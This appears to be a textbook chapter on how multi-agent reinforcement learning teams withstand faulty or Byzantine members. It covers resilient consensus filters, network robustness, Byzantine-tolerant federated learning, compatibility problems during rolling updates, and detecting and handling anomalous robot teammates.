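The training methods described so far run as one program with access to every agent's data. Some teams cannot learn this way, for example because each robot measures its own reward and keeps it private, or because the team keeps learning after deployment, when no central computer can reach every member. These agents learn from one another by sending value estimates, network parameters or *gradients*, the directions in which their own experience would change those parameters. A single faulty sender can then corrupt what all the others learn, even if its actions never interfere with theirs.

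### How one fixed value takes over a team

A common way to combine such data without a central computer is *averaging consensus*. In every round, each agent sends its current value $x$ to its neighbours, meaning the agents it can communicate with. It then replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and theirs:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive for the agent itself and its neighbours, and add up to 1. If every agent follows the rule and information can travel from any agent to any other, all the agents approach the same value.

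Suppose four factory agents estimate how many steps a belt takes to clear, and in each round the sound agents replace their estimates with the average of all four. Three start with 4, 5 and 6. The fourth is faulty and sends 100 in every round. The three sound agents all arrive at 28.75 after one round, and each further round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 100. After ten rounds they are at about 94.7. In a team of sixteen with one faulty agent, each round closes only a sixteenth of the gap, but the sound agents still converge to 100 because they keep averaging in a value that never changes.

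LeBlanc (2012), in *Resilient Cooperative Control of Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a larger network in which one agent's value was stuck at 2, and the values of all the others drifted to 2. A transmitter that keeps repeating its last value has the same effect without any malice. The swarm robots whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked held their group back in much the same way.

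### Dropping the extreme values

LeBlanc analyses a filter that Zhang and Sundaram introduced, called W-MSR (Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). An agent needs to know only the fault budget $f$, its own value and what its neighbours send. In each round it does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values. If one that it expects does not arrive, it uses its own value instead.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the $f$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $f$.
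3. Of the values below its own, it drops the $f$ lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than $f$.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose an agent has the value 5, its neighbours send 4, 6, 7 and 100, and $f=1$. The plain mean of the five numbers is 24.4. The filter drops the highest value, 100, and the lowest, 4, and the mean of the remaining three is 6. The 4 may well have been correct, but the filter drops values at both ends because the agent cannot tell whether a false value will be too high or too low.

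A false value can pass the filter only if it lies within the range of the sound agents' values. If an agent kept a value higher than that of any sound agent, the sender would have to be faulty. The agent would also have dropped $f$ other values at least as high, whose senders would have to be faulty too. That would make $f+1$ faulty neighbours, which exceeds the assumed limit of $f$. In the example, a faulty neighbour that sent 6.9 instead of 100 would get through, but it could only shift the result within the range of the sound values.

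LeBlanc's guarantee is that the sound agents' values stay within the range of their starting values and approach a common limit. The values stay within that range in any network where no agent has more than $f$ faulty neighbours, but whether they approach a common limit depends on which agents are linked. That limit need not be the average of the sound agents' starting values.

### Why sparse networks fail

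Suppose eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent exchanges values with the rest of its group and with one partner in the other group. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10, and no agent is faulty. With $f=1$, each agent drops its partner's value, because it is the only one that differs from its own, so the groups stay at 0 and 10 forever.

This network has low *r-robustness*, though it looks well connected because splitting it would require removing four agents. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. The eight agents above each have only one outside neighbour, so their network is only 1-robust.

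If a network is $(2f+1)$-robust, the filter brings the sound agents' values together despite $f$ Byzantine agents. In such a network, either the group of agents with the highest values or the group with the lowest, or both, must contain an agent with at least $2f+1$ neighbours outside its group. If that agent is in the highest group, at most $f$ of those neighbours are faulty, so at least $f+1$ are sound and have lower values. The agent drops at most $f$ values from below, so at least one sound value remains to lower the agent's own value.

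The number of links matters less than where they are, as four ways of connecting sixteen agents show:

| Network of 16 agents | Links | Robustness | Byzantine agents that $(2f+1)$-robustness allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Two fully linked groups of eight, with one partner each in the other group | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| Five fully linked agents, then eleven more that each link to three earlier ones | 43 | at least 3 | 1 |
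| Everyone linked to everyone | 120 | 8 | 3 |

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For a continuous-time version of the filter, LeBlanc proves that the sound agents agree if and only if the network connecting them is $(f+1)$-robust. Under this condition, a fully linked network of sixteen agents can tolerate five Byzantine members, which matches the $3f+1$ bound for unsigned messages.

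A better filter cannot make up for too few connections in the network. LeBlanc shows that a closely related form of robustness is necessary for any method in which agents use only their neighbours' values, even if the faulty agents merely stop updating. If an agent has $f$ neighbours outside its group and they all contradict the group, all $f$ could be faulty, so the agent cannot safely move towards them. Methods that trace messages along several routes can do better, but they also fail if removing $2f$ or fewer agents could split the network. Removing two agents can split a ring, so no method can guarantee agreement in a ring with one faulty agent.

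Robots with short-range radio will often form networks of this kind, but it is hard to check how robust a given network is. The check compares pairs of groups of agents, and there are about 21 million pairs for sixteen agents and about six billion billion for forty. The problem is NP-hard in general, and Usevitch and Panagou, in *Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, call this a key obstacle to using such filters in practice. They recast the check as an optimisation problem, so that standard software can find a lower bound on the network's robustness and raise it step by step. A designer can also avoid the check by building the network as in the third row of the table, since an r-robust network stays r-robust when a newcomer joins with at least $r$ links to it.

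### An agent that stops listening

In reinforcement learning, the quantities that agents average determine what they try to achieve. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies an actor-critic method in which each agent sees the full state but only its own reward. The goal is to maximise the average of all the agents' rewards, so each agent keeps two estimates, one of the team's average reward and one of the value of each state. After every step, it adjusts both estimates using its own reward, sends their parameters to its neighbours and averages them with the parameters it receives. It then uses the estimates to improve its policy.

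In the attack, one agent keeps learning from its own reward and sending out its parameters, but does not average them with the other agents' parameters. Figura and colleagues prove that all the other agents' estimates converge to the attacker's, so the whole team learns policies that serve the attacker's reward. The proof assumes that there is only one attacker and that the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features.

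They also tested the attack with neural networks, using five agents that each had to reach a target cell on a 6 × 6 grid without colliding. Without an attacker, all five learned to reach their targets. When one of the five was an attacker, only the attacker reached its target in the run they show, and the other four did much worse.

The attacker in this experiment did not need to make up any numbers. A robot whose receiver has failed but whose transmitter still works would behave the same way, and the team would gradually come to serve that robot.

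### Filtering what a neighbour has learned

W-MSR filters single numbers, whereas a learned value function may have thousands of parameters. Agents can apply the filter to each parameter separately, but parameters that are plausible individually can still produce an implausible estimate together. Suppose an estimate is the sum of two parameters. One sound agent has 0 and 10, another has 10 and 0, and both estimate 10. A faulty agent that sends 10 and 10 stays within the range of the sound agents' values for each parameter, but its estimate is 20.

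Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, found such an error in a small example. Three sound agents received rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one of two states, while a Byzantine agent kept sending the same two false parameters. When the sound agents filtered each parameter separately, their estimate of the average reward in that state rose above 3, the highest reward any of them received there. Requiring exact agreement on whole lists of parameters is also impractical. Figura and colleagues cite a result that the number of sound agents would have to grow with the number of faulty ones multiplied by the number of parameters.

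Their own method reduces each neighbour's message to a single number before filtering:

1. Each agent updates its parameters using its own reward and sends them to its neighbours.
2. The receiver works out how far each neighbour's parameters would move its own estimate for the situation the team is in at that moment.
3. It applies the W-MSR rule to these numbers.
4. It changes its own parameters by the average of those that remain.

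For an estimate of the form $\phi^{\top} v$, where $\phi$ lists the features of the current state and $v$ the parameters, the number that agent $i$ computes for neighbour $j$ is

$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{\phi^{\top}(\tilde v_j - v_i)}{\alpha\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2}$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ are the parameters received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A faulty agent may send any parameters, but only their effect on this one estimate matters. In the example with three non-faulty agents, the overestimate disappeared.

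The guarantee requires at most $f$ Byzantine agents, whose behaviour must eventually settle down, a $(2f+1)$-robust network, and estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features. The sound agents' estimates then agree in the long run, and their policies converge with probability one to the neighbourhood of a *local* optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This optimum takes the faulty agents' settled behaviour as given. The filter protects the sound agents from bad messages, but it can't stop a faulty agent from blocking a belt, so the policies have to cope with that.

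Figura and colleagues tested a version with neural networks, which the proof does not cover, on the same kind of grid with five agents. In three separate cases, one agent ignored the others' parameters, sent constant ones, or taught the team to minimise its own reward. The sound agents did poorly in all three cases without filtering, but learned good policies when they filtered with $f=1$. When no agent was faulty, filtering made almost no difference. The researchers averaged five runs per case and never tested more than one faulty agent at a time.

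How close the team gets to the optimum depends on how much the sound agents' rewards differ. If they all receive the same reward, the error in their estimates disappears, and Byzantine agents can no longer harm learning through their messages. Teams with a common reward, like the factory team of Phan and colleagues, benefit from this, although their agents also have less need to exchange estimates.

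### When honest agents disagree

When sound agents receive different rewards, it is generally impossible to determine their average reward exactly if some agents are Byzantine, so the remaining error is not specific to one algorithm. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) cites Hairi and colleagues (2024) for this impossibility result.

A team cannot always distinguish a faulty report from a sound one. Suppose five agents report their average delay in steps, and four report 2 while the fifth reports 12. If all five are sound, the true average is 4. If the fifth is faulty, the average of the sound agents is 2. The messages are the same in both cases, so any procedure must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. The other agents cannot check the fifth agent's report, because only that agent observes its own reward.

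If the five agents are fully linked and use W-MSR with $f=1$, they settle on 2 either way. The four agents with low values drop the 12 in every round, and the fifth agent's value gradually falls to 2. This is the right answer if the fifth agent is faulty. But it could also be a sound agent that works beside the entry belt and is the only one to experience the jams there. The team would then ignore the delay it most needs to reduce.

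A larger fault budget makes this worse, since with $f=2$ the filter can ignore two honest agents with unusually high values and two with unusually low ones. If the budget is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. The filter also slows learning, because dropping values has the same effect as removing links. In LeBlanc's simulations, agents took longer to reach agreement with the filter than without it.

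Defences that judge agents over a longer period can make the same mistake. In *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021), the defence marked a sound agent as probably hostile at the start of training, when the agents' policies still had little in common, and corrected this later. W-MSR keeps no record between rounds, so an agent regains its influence as soon as its values are no longer extreme, but an agent whose circumstances are permanently different may never regain it.

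### Exact learning when only the links are faulty

Lee and Panagou avoid the impossibility result by assuming a milder kind of fault, in which every agent works correctly but an attacker can interfere with communication. In each round, the attacker can alter or block messages in both directions on up to $f$ links, for example by hacking or jamming a radio channel.

Their method builds on a distributed form of Q-learning. Each agent $i$ keeps a table of estimated costs $Q^i$, so lower values are better. When the team takes the joint action $u$ in state $x$ and reaches state $x'$, the agent updates the entry for that pair:

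$$Q^i_{x,u} \leftarrow Q^i_{x,u} - \beta\sum_{j}\big(Q^i_{x,u}-Q^j_{x,u}\big) + \alpha\Big(c^i + \gamma\min_{v} Q^i_{x',v} - Q^i_{x,u}\Big)$$

The $\beta$ term moves the agent's estimates towards the others' estimates, and the $\alpha$ term is ordinary Q-learning from the agent's own cost $c^i$. Without attacks, all the tables converge to the true costs for the team as a whole.

Filters like W-MSR disturb this balance because they can make influence one-sided. The agent with the value 5 dropped its neighbour's 4, but that neighbour may well have kept the 5. The first agent's costs then count for more than the second's, and the result is biased. Lee and Panagou therefore check whether a value is genuine, however extreme it may be:

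1. Each agent sends its current estimate to its neighbours, labelled with its own number.
2. Each neighbour discards messages with suspicious labels, such as a number that appears twice, and passes the rest on.
3. An agent accepts a value as agent $k$'s only if at least $3f+1$ copies of it agree.
4. It uses the accepted values in its update.

The threshold comes from counting how many copies of a value can be false. In the first exchange, $f$ attacked links can give a false value to up to $2f$ agents, one at each end of each link. These agents pass it on as if it were true, and $f$ more attacked links can add another $f$ false copies in the second exchange. At most $3f$ copies can therefore be false. For enough true copies to get through, two agents need $6f+1$ neighbours in common, where a direct link between them counts as one.

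The full condition is that any two agents have either at least $6f+1$ such neighbours in common or none at all, and that the pairs that share neighbours connect the whole team. A computer can check this condition quickly, but it cannot do the same for r-robustness. If the condition always holds and the team keeps trying every action in every state, each agent's table converges with probability one to the exact optimal values. Each agent must also see the full state and the joint action, which the factory agents cannot do.

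Lee and Panagou tested the method with ten simulated robots that had to complete six tasks in order, choosing a pair of robots for each. In every round, an attacker replaced the values on one randomly chosen link with 10,000. Under this attack, an earlier method that drops extreme values chose the wrong pair for four of the six tasks. The new method found the best pair for all six, as ordinary distributed Q-learning did without an attack.

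Exactness requires a large, densely linked team. A team needs at least eight members to withstand one attacked link and fourteen to withstand two, so the four-agent factory cannot use the method. With sixteen agents and $f=1$, Lee and Panagou's construction uses 84 of the 120 possible links. Each agent also has to relay all its neighbours' values at every step. Digital signatures would expose altered messages with fewer copies, but they could not recover blocked ones.

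The method does not protect against an agent that is itself faulty. The others would accept a false reading from a broken sensor, as they would under Byzantine agreement, because the check confirms only what an agent sent.

### Learning from many separate copies

Faulty agents are easier to identify when all agents have the same task. This is usually the case in *federated* reinforcement learning, where each agent works in its own copy of the environment and all of them improve one shared policy. For example, if the agents are robots in separate but identical factories, a faulty robot cannot block the others and can harm them only through what it sends.

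*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a central server that all the agents trust. In each round, the server sends out the current policy, and each agent runs it for a batch of episodes and returns the average gradient. The server compares the gradients with a median and averages those that pass this check. It then uses this average and a few episodes of its own to improve the policy.

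Gradients from working agents differ only by chance, but in reinforcement learning these differences are large because the same policy can do well in one episode and badly in the next. A faulty agent can therefore hide a false gradient in the noise. Fan and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over batches and reusing earlier gradients to correct new ones. They also assume a known limit on how far any single episode's gradient can be from the true gradient.

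Their guarantee holds if fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine. With $K$ agents, of which a share $\alpha$ is faulty, the number of episodes each agent needs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{K^{2/3}} + \alpha^{4/3}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable value for the expected square of the remaining gradient. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy hardly improve it any more, not that it is the best policy possible. The formula also leaves out constant factors, which may differ between the two terms.

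With no faulty agents, eight robots each need about a quarter as many episodes as a robot learning alone. Faulty agents limit this benefit, because the second term does not shrink as the group grows. If a tenth of the agents are faulty and the constants are equal, the two terms match at 100 agents, and adding more agents could at most halve the episodes each one needs. Robots in factories with different layouts would also have different gradients even if none were faulty, and the server could again wrongly treat an unusual robot as faulty.

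The trusted server is a single point of failure. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) removes the server. The agents filter the gradients themselves, then run a Byzantine agreement procedure that keeps non-faulty agents from diverging when a faulty one sends them different gradients. In the paper's experiments, learning still became faster as more agents took part, and the method withstood several kinds of Byzantine attack.

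## Updating members, and detecting and removing faulty ones

Filters and agreement procedures limit what a faulty agent can teach its teammates, but they don't remove the agent from the factory. The operator of a working team has to replace members from time to time, and also has to notice unintended changes in members.

### Installing a new version

Companies that run many computers rarely update all of them at once. In a *rolling update*, they update a few machines at a time while the others keep working. Before that, they often make a *trial release*, in which a few machines run the new version and engineers compare them with the rest. They check that machines running the old and new versions can work together (*version compatibility*), and they keep the old version so that they can return to it (a *rollback*).

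All four practices are harder with a learned team. A rolling update of sixteen agents passes through fifteen mixed teams, and each of them has to keep the factory running. With conventional software, engineers can check compatibility against a written description of the messages that programs exchange. Learned agents rely on habits that such a description does not include, so a new version can pass this check and still be incompatible.

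A trial release needs a measure of how well the new version does. When the agents share a common reward, the operator sees only the team's total, in which one agent's effect is small. Suppose the team's return has a standard deviation of 4 points across episodes, and one new agent lowers the average by half a point. By the usual statistical formula, the operator needs about 1,000 episodes with the new agent and 1,000 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

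Rolling an agent back to an earlier version is simple only if its teammates have stopped learning. If they have spent a week adapting to the new version, they are no longer used to the old one. The operator therefore has to save and restore the whole team's policies together.

### Why a better policy can make the team worse

Suppose sixteen agents meet in pairs at narrow belts. Two old agents earn 1 point per meeting. Two new ones earn 1.1 points because the new version is faster. An old and a new agent earn nothing, because each waits for the other. If all 120 possible pairs meet equally often, the average reward changes as follows during a rolling update:

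| Updated agents | Mixed pairs | Average reward per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 48 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.10 |

Updating one agent in a trial lowers the reward by an eighth, so the operator would probably reject an update that is 10 per cent better once every agent has it. The operator could also accept a bad update. A new version that always gives way causes no trouble when all its teammates go first, but two copies of it would wait for each other forever. A trial should therefore include at least two updated agents, and preferably a fully updated team in a simulator or a second factory.

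Replacing all sixteen agents during a short stop avoids mixing old and new versions in one team, but a flaw in the new version then affects every agent at once.

### Agents that trained separately

Researchers measure this kind of incompatibility by comparing agents' scores in *self-play*, where they play with their training partners, and *cross-play*, where they play with agents from separate training runs. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if at least one chooses the third. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the two conventions worth 2 points. Across many training runs, half of the cross-play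 pairings match and half clash, so the average score is 0, whereas agents that always chose the third action would earn 1.

The best-known measurements come from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. The maximum score is 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs with three random starts each. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) was the strongest learning method for the game at the time.

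| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods looked equally good in self-play. In cross-play, the plain SAD agents failed almost completely because their hints had private meanings. One agent would hint at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner would take the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

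The fall to 2.52 overstates the effect of only retraining the same network, because most of these pairs also differed in network design. Hu and colleagues report that the best published self-play agent, which they had selected for its cross-play score, still scored 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random start.

*Other-Play*, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, targets conventions that rest on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffles them separately for each player in every training episode, and what one player sees as blue may be red to the other. A rule such as "blue means discard" then earns nothing. Formally, the method looks for

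$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,J(\pi_1,\,\phi(\pi_2))\,\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents from different runs match a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9-point lever because it is the only one that strangers can single out.

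Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance, and many conventions have nothing to do with symmetry. In the factory, "eastbound agents go first" and "westbound agents go first" are not relabellings of each other, because the entry is on the left and the exit is on the right. If both rules score equally well, Other-Play chooses between them by chance, as ordinary training does.

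Larger teams lose more performance when their members come from different training runs. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, the score of Other-Play agents fell from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 when all three came from different runs. Teams of three different agents also did worse than teams with two copies of one agent and one agent from another run. An operator should therefore finish one update before starting the next, so that the factory never contains more than two versions.

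### Newer results on unfamiliar partners

Forkel and colleagues found a remedy that is simpler than Other-Play and doesn't require a list of symmetries. Many training methods give agents a small *entropy bonus* for keeping their choices random, so that they continue to explore. Forkel and colleagues prove that if this bonus is large enough, training can settle on only one joint policy, whatever its random start, so agents from separate runs are fully compatible. After training, engineers can remove the remaining randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action. In Hanabi, an ordinary actor-critic method with a bonus weight of 0.05 achieved nearly perfect cross-play and, according to the researchers, surpassed all earlier specialised methods.

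Their proof assumes policies stored as tables, and the policy that all runs agree on may be a bad one. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, a bonus large enough to make every run converge to the same policy produced extremely poor play. But the researchers' practical advice is easy to follow. They suggest trying much larger bonuses than usual and measuring cross-play as well as self-play.

An update usually changes the program as well as the random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing both makes agents cooperate less well than changing the seed alone, in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They wrote 22 implementations of Other-Play that differed in details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each on Yokai with eight random seeds. Agents from the same implementation scored 4.89 on average with one another, and agents from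 different implementations scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

The researchers had first discarded eleven of the 22 implementations because their agents played poorly even with their own partners. An operator would do the same before releasing an update, so this does not weaken the result much. A greater limitation is that every agent used Other-Play on top of the same basic algorithm, in a single game, so the experiment provides little evidence about a new version that learns in an entirely different way.

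*Ad hoc teamwork* drops the assumption that the partners have anything in common. An agent has to join teammates it has never met and work out during the task how they behave. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes the dominant approach as training with a diverse population of partners, so that the agent encounters many conventions. This doesn't always work, as Hu and colleagues had found when they trained a population of agents on Hanabi and got poor cross-play.

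*JaxAHT* (2026) ran a large comparison of ad hoc methods on Hanabi, foraging and a cooking game, and found that none was consistently the best. Methods that model each teammate helped mainly where teammates had distinct roles. The paper also found that reinforcement learning from scratch underestimates the best score possible with a given partner. A newcomer can therefore appear close to optimal just because that estimate is too low.

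Training with antagonists doesn't fill this gap. RADAR's protagonists meet teammates that trained alongside them or that were trained to make the team fail, but never a competent agent with different habits. An agent should keep out of an antagonist's way, but it may do better to let an updated teammate go first. Kazari and Dán add that agents facing an adversary unlike the one they trained with may not even achieve the worst-case value that their training was meant to guarantee.

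An operator can avoid much of the problem by training the new version with both frozen copies of the old agents and copies of itself. The new version then learns to work with the mix of old and new agents at every stage of the rolling update. But it also picks up the old agents' habits, including any that made the old team slow.

### Noticing that a member has stopped

For changes that nobody planned, the team needs a way to find out that something is wrong. Chandra and Toueg set out the theory for crashed computers in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). A failure detector in their sense gives each computer a list of others that it currently suspects. The list may be wrong and may change. They judge detectors by two properties:

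- *Completeness* means that the working computers eventually suspect every crashed one for good.
- *Accuracy* means that they do not suspect computers that work.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting everyone or accurate by suspecting nobody. A typical detector expects a regular signal from each computer and suspects any whose signal is late. If the signal then arrives, the detector drops the suspicion and waits longer next time, which delays the detection of real crashes but doesn't prevent it. For example, a detector with a limit of three steps may wrongly suspect a slow agent, then raise the limit to four, then to five, until it stops making that mistake.

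Chandra and Toueg proved that a detector can be useful even if it never stops making mistakes. Computers can reach agreement if every crashed computer is eventually suspected by some working one, more than half of the computers keep working, and, from some moment on, at least one working computer is not suspected by any other working computer. This avoids the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues in practice, because real networks usually work well enough for long enough to let the computers agree.

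Silence is easy to detect because each agent is expected to send a signal every fixed number of steps, whatever the task. Bad behaviour is harder to detect because an observer needs to know which moves would have been right in that situation. A faulty agent can also keep sending its signal on time, as the swarm robots with dead motors did. In the factory, even a complete stop is ambiguous, since doing nothing is one of the six permitted actions and a working agent may have good reason to wait.

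### Predicting what a teammate will do

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn what to expect from each other. After the team has finished training, its members play another 20,000 episodes, during which each agent trains one neural network for each teammate. The network receives the agent's own observations and predicts the probability of each action that the teammate might take next. At work, the agent compares the prediction $p_t$ with the action $a_t$ that the teammate really takes:

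$$z_t = \log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_{a} p_t(a)}$$

The score is 0 if the teammate does the most likely thing and negative otherwise. Suppose the network gives "east" a probability of 0.6, "wait" 0.3 and "north" 0.02. Waiting then scores −0.7 and going north scores −3.4. If all six actions are equally likely, any of them scores 0, so the score does not penalize a teammate for being hard to predict. The agent averages the scores over recent steps or the whole episode, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

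Kazari and colleagues tested this with one compromised agent per team. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen episode with an attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Attacker picks the agent's actions | Attacker distorts its observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, five units | 1.000 | 0.999 |
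| StarCraft, ten units | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Pursuit, three hunters | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging, five agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the ten-unit battle, the team detected these attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, out of a maximum of 150, with hardly any false alarms. In pursuit, detection took a larger share of the 25 steps, because almost any move is plausible early in the chase.

The researchers also trained attackers that knew the detector and tried to stay below its threshold. In most tasks, an attacker could avoid detection only by behaving almost normally, which limited the damage. In the foraging task, however, one attacker did as much harm as the most destructive one, and the team caught it only about 20 per cent of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents may have seen too little of what their teammates saw, or that the task required such precise cooperation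 that a slight deviation ruined it. Both conditions apply to the factory, where agents see a 5 × 5 area and one badly timed stop can close the entry.

Robots often choose continuous quantities, such as the force of a motor, for which a list of action probabilities is impractical. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025), each network therefore predicts a bell-shaped distribution over the possible actions. The score then has a known average of $m=-d/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma=\sqrt{d/2}$ for a sound agent whose action has $d$ components, as long as the prediction is right. This lets the detector add up deviations over time:

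$$c_t = \max\Big\{0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\Big\}$$

The constant $w$ makes the sum drift back to zero when the teammate behaves normally. For example, with four components and $w=0.5$, a score of −5 at every step adds about 1.6 each time, so the sum reaches an alarm limit of 8 at the fifth step. A second sum detects deviations in the other direction, when a teammate follows the prediction suspiciously well.

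The AUC for the most harmful attack was at least 0.993 in all four tasks, but weaker attacks were harder to detect. The next table uses the average rewards in the paper to compare each attack's damage with that of the most harmful attack on the same task.

| Task and attack | Share of the greatest damage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pistons moving a ball, slightly shifted actions | 9% | 0.581 |
| Simple pursuit, slightly shifted actions | 31% | 0.653 |
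| Walking robots carrying a load, slightly shifted actions | 32% | 0.674 |
| Larger pursuit game, random actions | 66% | 0.677 |
| Simple pursuit, random actions | 91% | 0.843 |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. That holds in the piston task, but in the larger pursuit game an agent acting at random did two-thirds of the greatest possible damage, and detection was barely better than guessing. An accidental fault is more likely to resemble random or slightly shifted actions than a carefully trained attack, so the rows for those actions matter more to most operators than the rows with near-perfect detection.

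The method also assumes that every agent has at least one teammate that can observe its actions throughout, which isn't guaranteed when agents have a short field of view. A team of sixteen needs 240 prediction networks, or sixteen if all observers of an agent share one, which worked equally well in the tests. Every planned update makes these networks out of date, so unless the operator retrains them for the new version before its release, the team will report the updated agent as faulty.

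### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are faulty, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them but also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the sound ones. Among 10,000 agents, 100 are faulty and cause 95 alarms, while the 9,900 sound ones cause 495. The probability that an alarm is true is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.95}{0.01\times 0.95 + 0.99\times 0.05} = \frac{95}{590} \approx 16\%$$

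The detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, without missing more faults, for nine out of ten alarms to be correct.

Waiting for a second alarm takes fewer resources. If the detector's errors on two occasions were independent, an agent that triggered it twice would have a 78 per cent chance of being faulty, and the detector would still catch 90 per cent of the faulty agents. In practice, the errors will often have a common cause. For example, a sound agent working in an unusual part of the factory will look just as unusual the second time.

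The number of observers also affects how often sound agents are falsely accused. In their experiments, Kazari and colleagues counted an agent as compromised as soon as any teammate raised an alarm. With fifteen observers that each have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and independent errors, this rule would flag a sound agent 14 per cent of the time. Requiring two observers to agree would reduce this to about 1 per cent, and would stop a single faulty observer from having a sound teammate removed. Kazari and colleagues mention such a rule as an option, but it can't work where only one agent is close enough to observe the suspect.

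How sure the team should be before it acts depends on what a mistake costs. In the factory, leaving out time penalties, a sound agent contributes 5 points if it finishes its job. A faulty agent on the entry belt can cost the three others in a team of four up to 15 points. If someone could remove the suspect from the belt, doing so would pay when the probability $p$ that it is faulty satisfies

$$15p > 5(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 25\%$$

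One alarm, which puts the probability of a fault at 16 per cent, is not enough to justify removing an agent, but two independent alarms are. In a team of sixteen, the other agents can lose 75 points, so the threshold for removal falls to about 6 per cent and a single alarm would be enough. If the suspected agent stands in a hub, where it blocks nobody, removing it gains nothing, however certain the fault is.

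### What to do with a suspect

Removal is the most drastic way to deal with one agent, and a team has milder options.

| Response | What it requires | Where it fails | Cost if the agent was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore its messages | Teammates that can manage without them | The agent does harm by its actions | Lost information |
| Give its task to another agent | A spare agent that can take over | The agent is in the way | Some duplicated work |
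| Restrict it, for example to low speed or to part of the floor | Controls that the agent's own software cannot override | Standing still is what does the harm | Slower work |
| Restart it from a saved version | A saved version that is known to work | Broken hardware, or a flaw already present in the saved version | A short interruption |
| Stop the whole team | A state in which everything can safely stand still | Stopping is itself dangerous | All work during the stop |

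When most alarms are false, it makes sense to begin with measures that are easy to reverse. The team could ignore a suspect member's reports after one alarm, restrict that member after a second and restart it after a third. This sequence is too slow if a robot is about to hit somebody, in which case the operator should stop everything before investigating.

Restarting a learned agent can cause a problem that ordinary programs mostly avoid, because many policies use a network with a memory of what the agent has observed since the episode began. If the agent restarts after thirty steps, its memory is empty while the factory is already busy, a combination that never occurred in training. Saving the memory together with the network would help, but if a false observation caused the trouble, the saved memory may still contain that observation. Including such restarts in training is safer.

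The rest of the team also has to adapt when an operator responds to a faulty agent. If four agents have always trained together and the operator removes one, the other three must work in a smaller team than they trained in, even though the removal was meant to help them. Including episodes with missing members in training prepares them for this.

### Recovery from any state

All of these responses assume that somebody has found the faulty agent. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), Dijkstra described systems that recover without anyone detecting the error or working out its cause. A system is *self-stabilising* if, from any state, it reaches a correct state after a limited number of steps and then stays correct.

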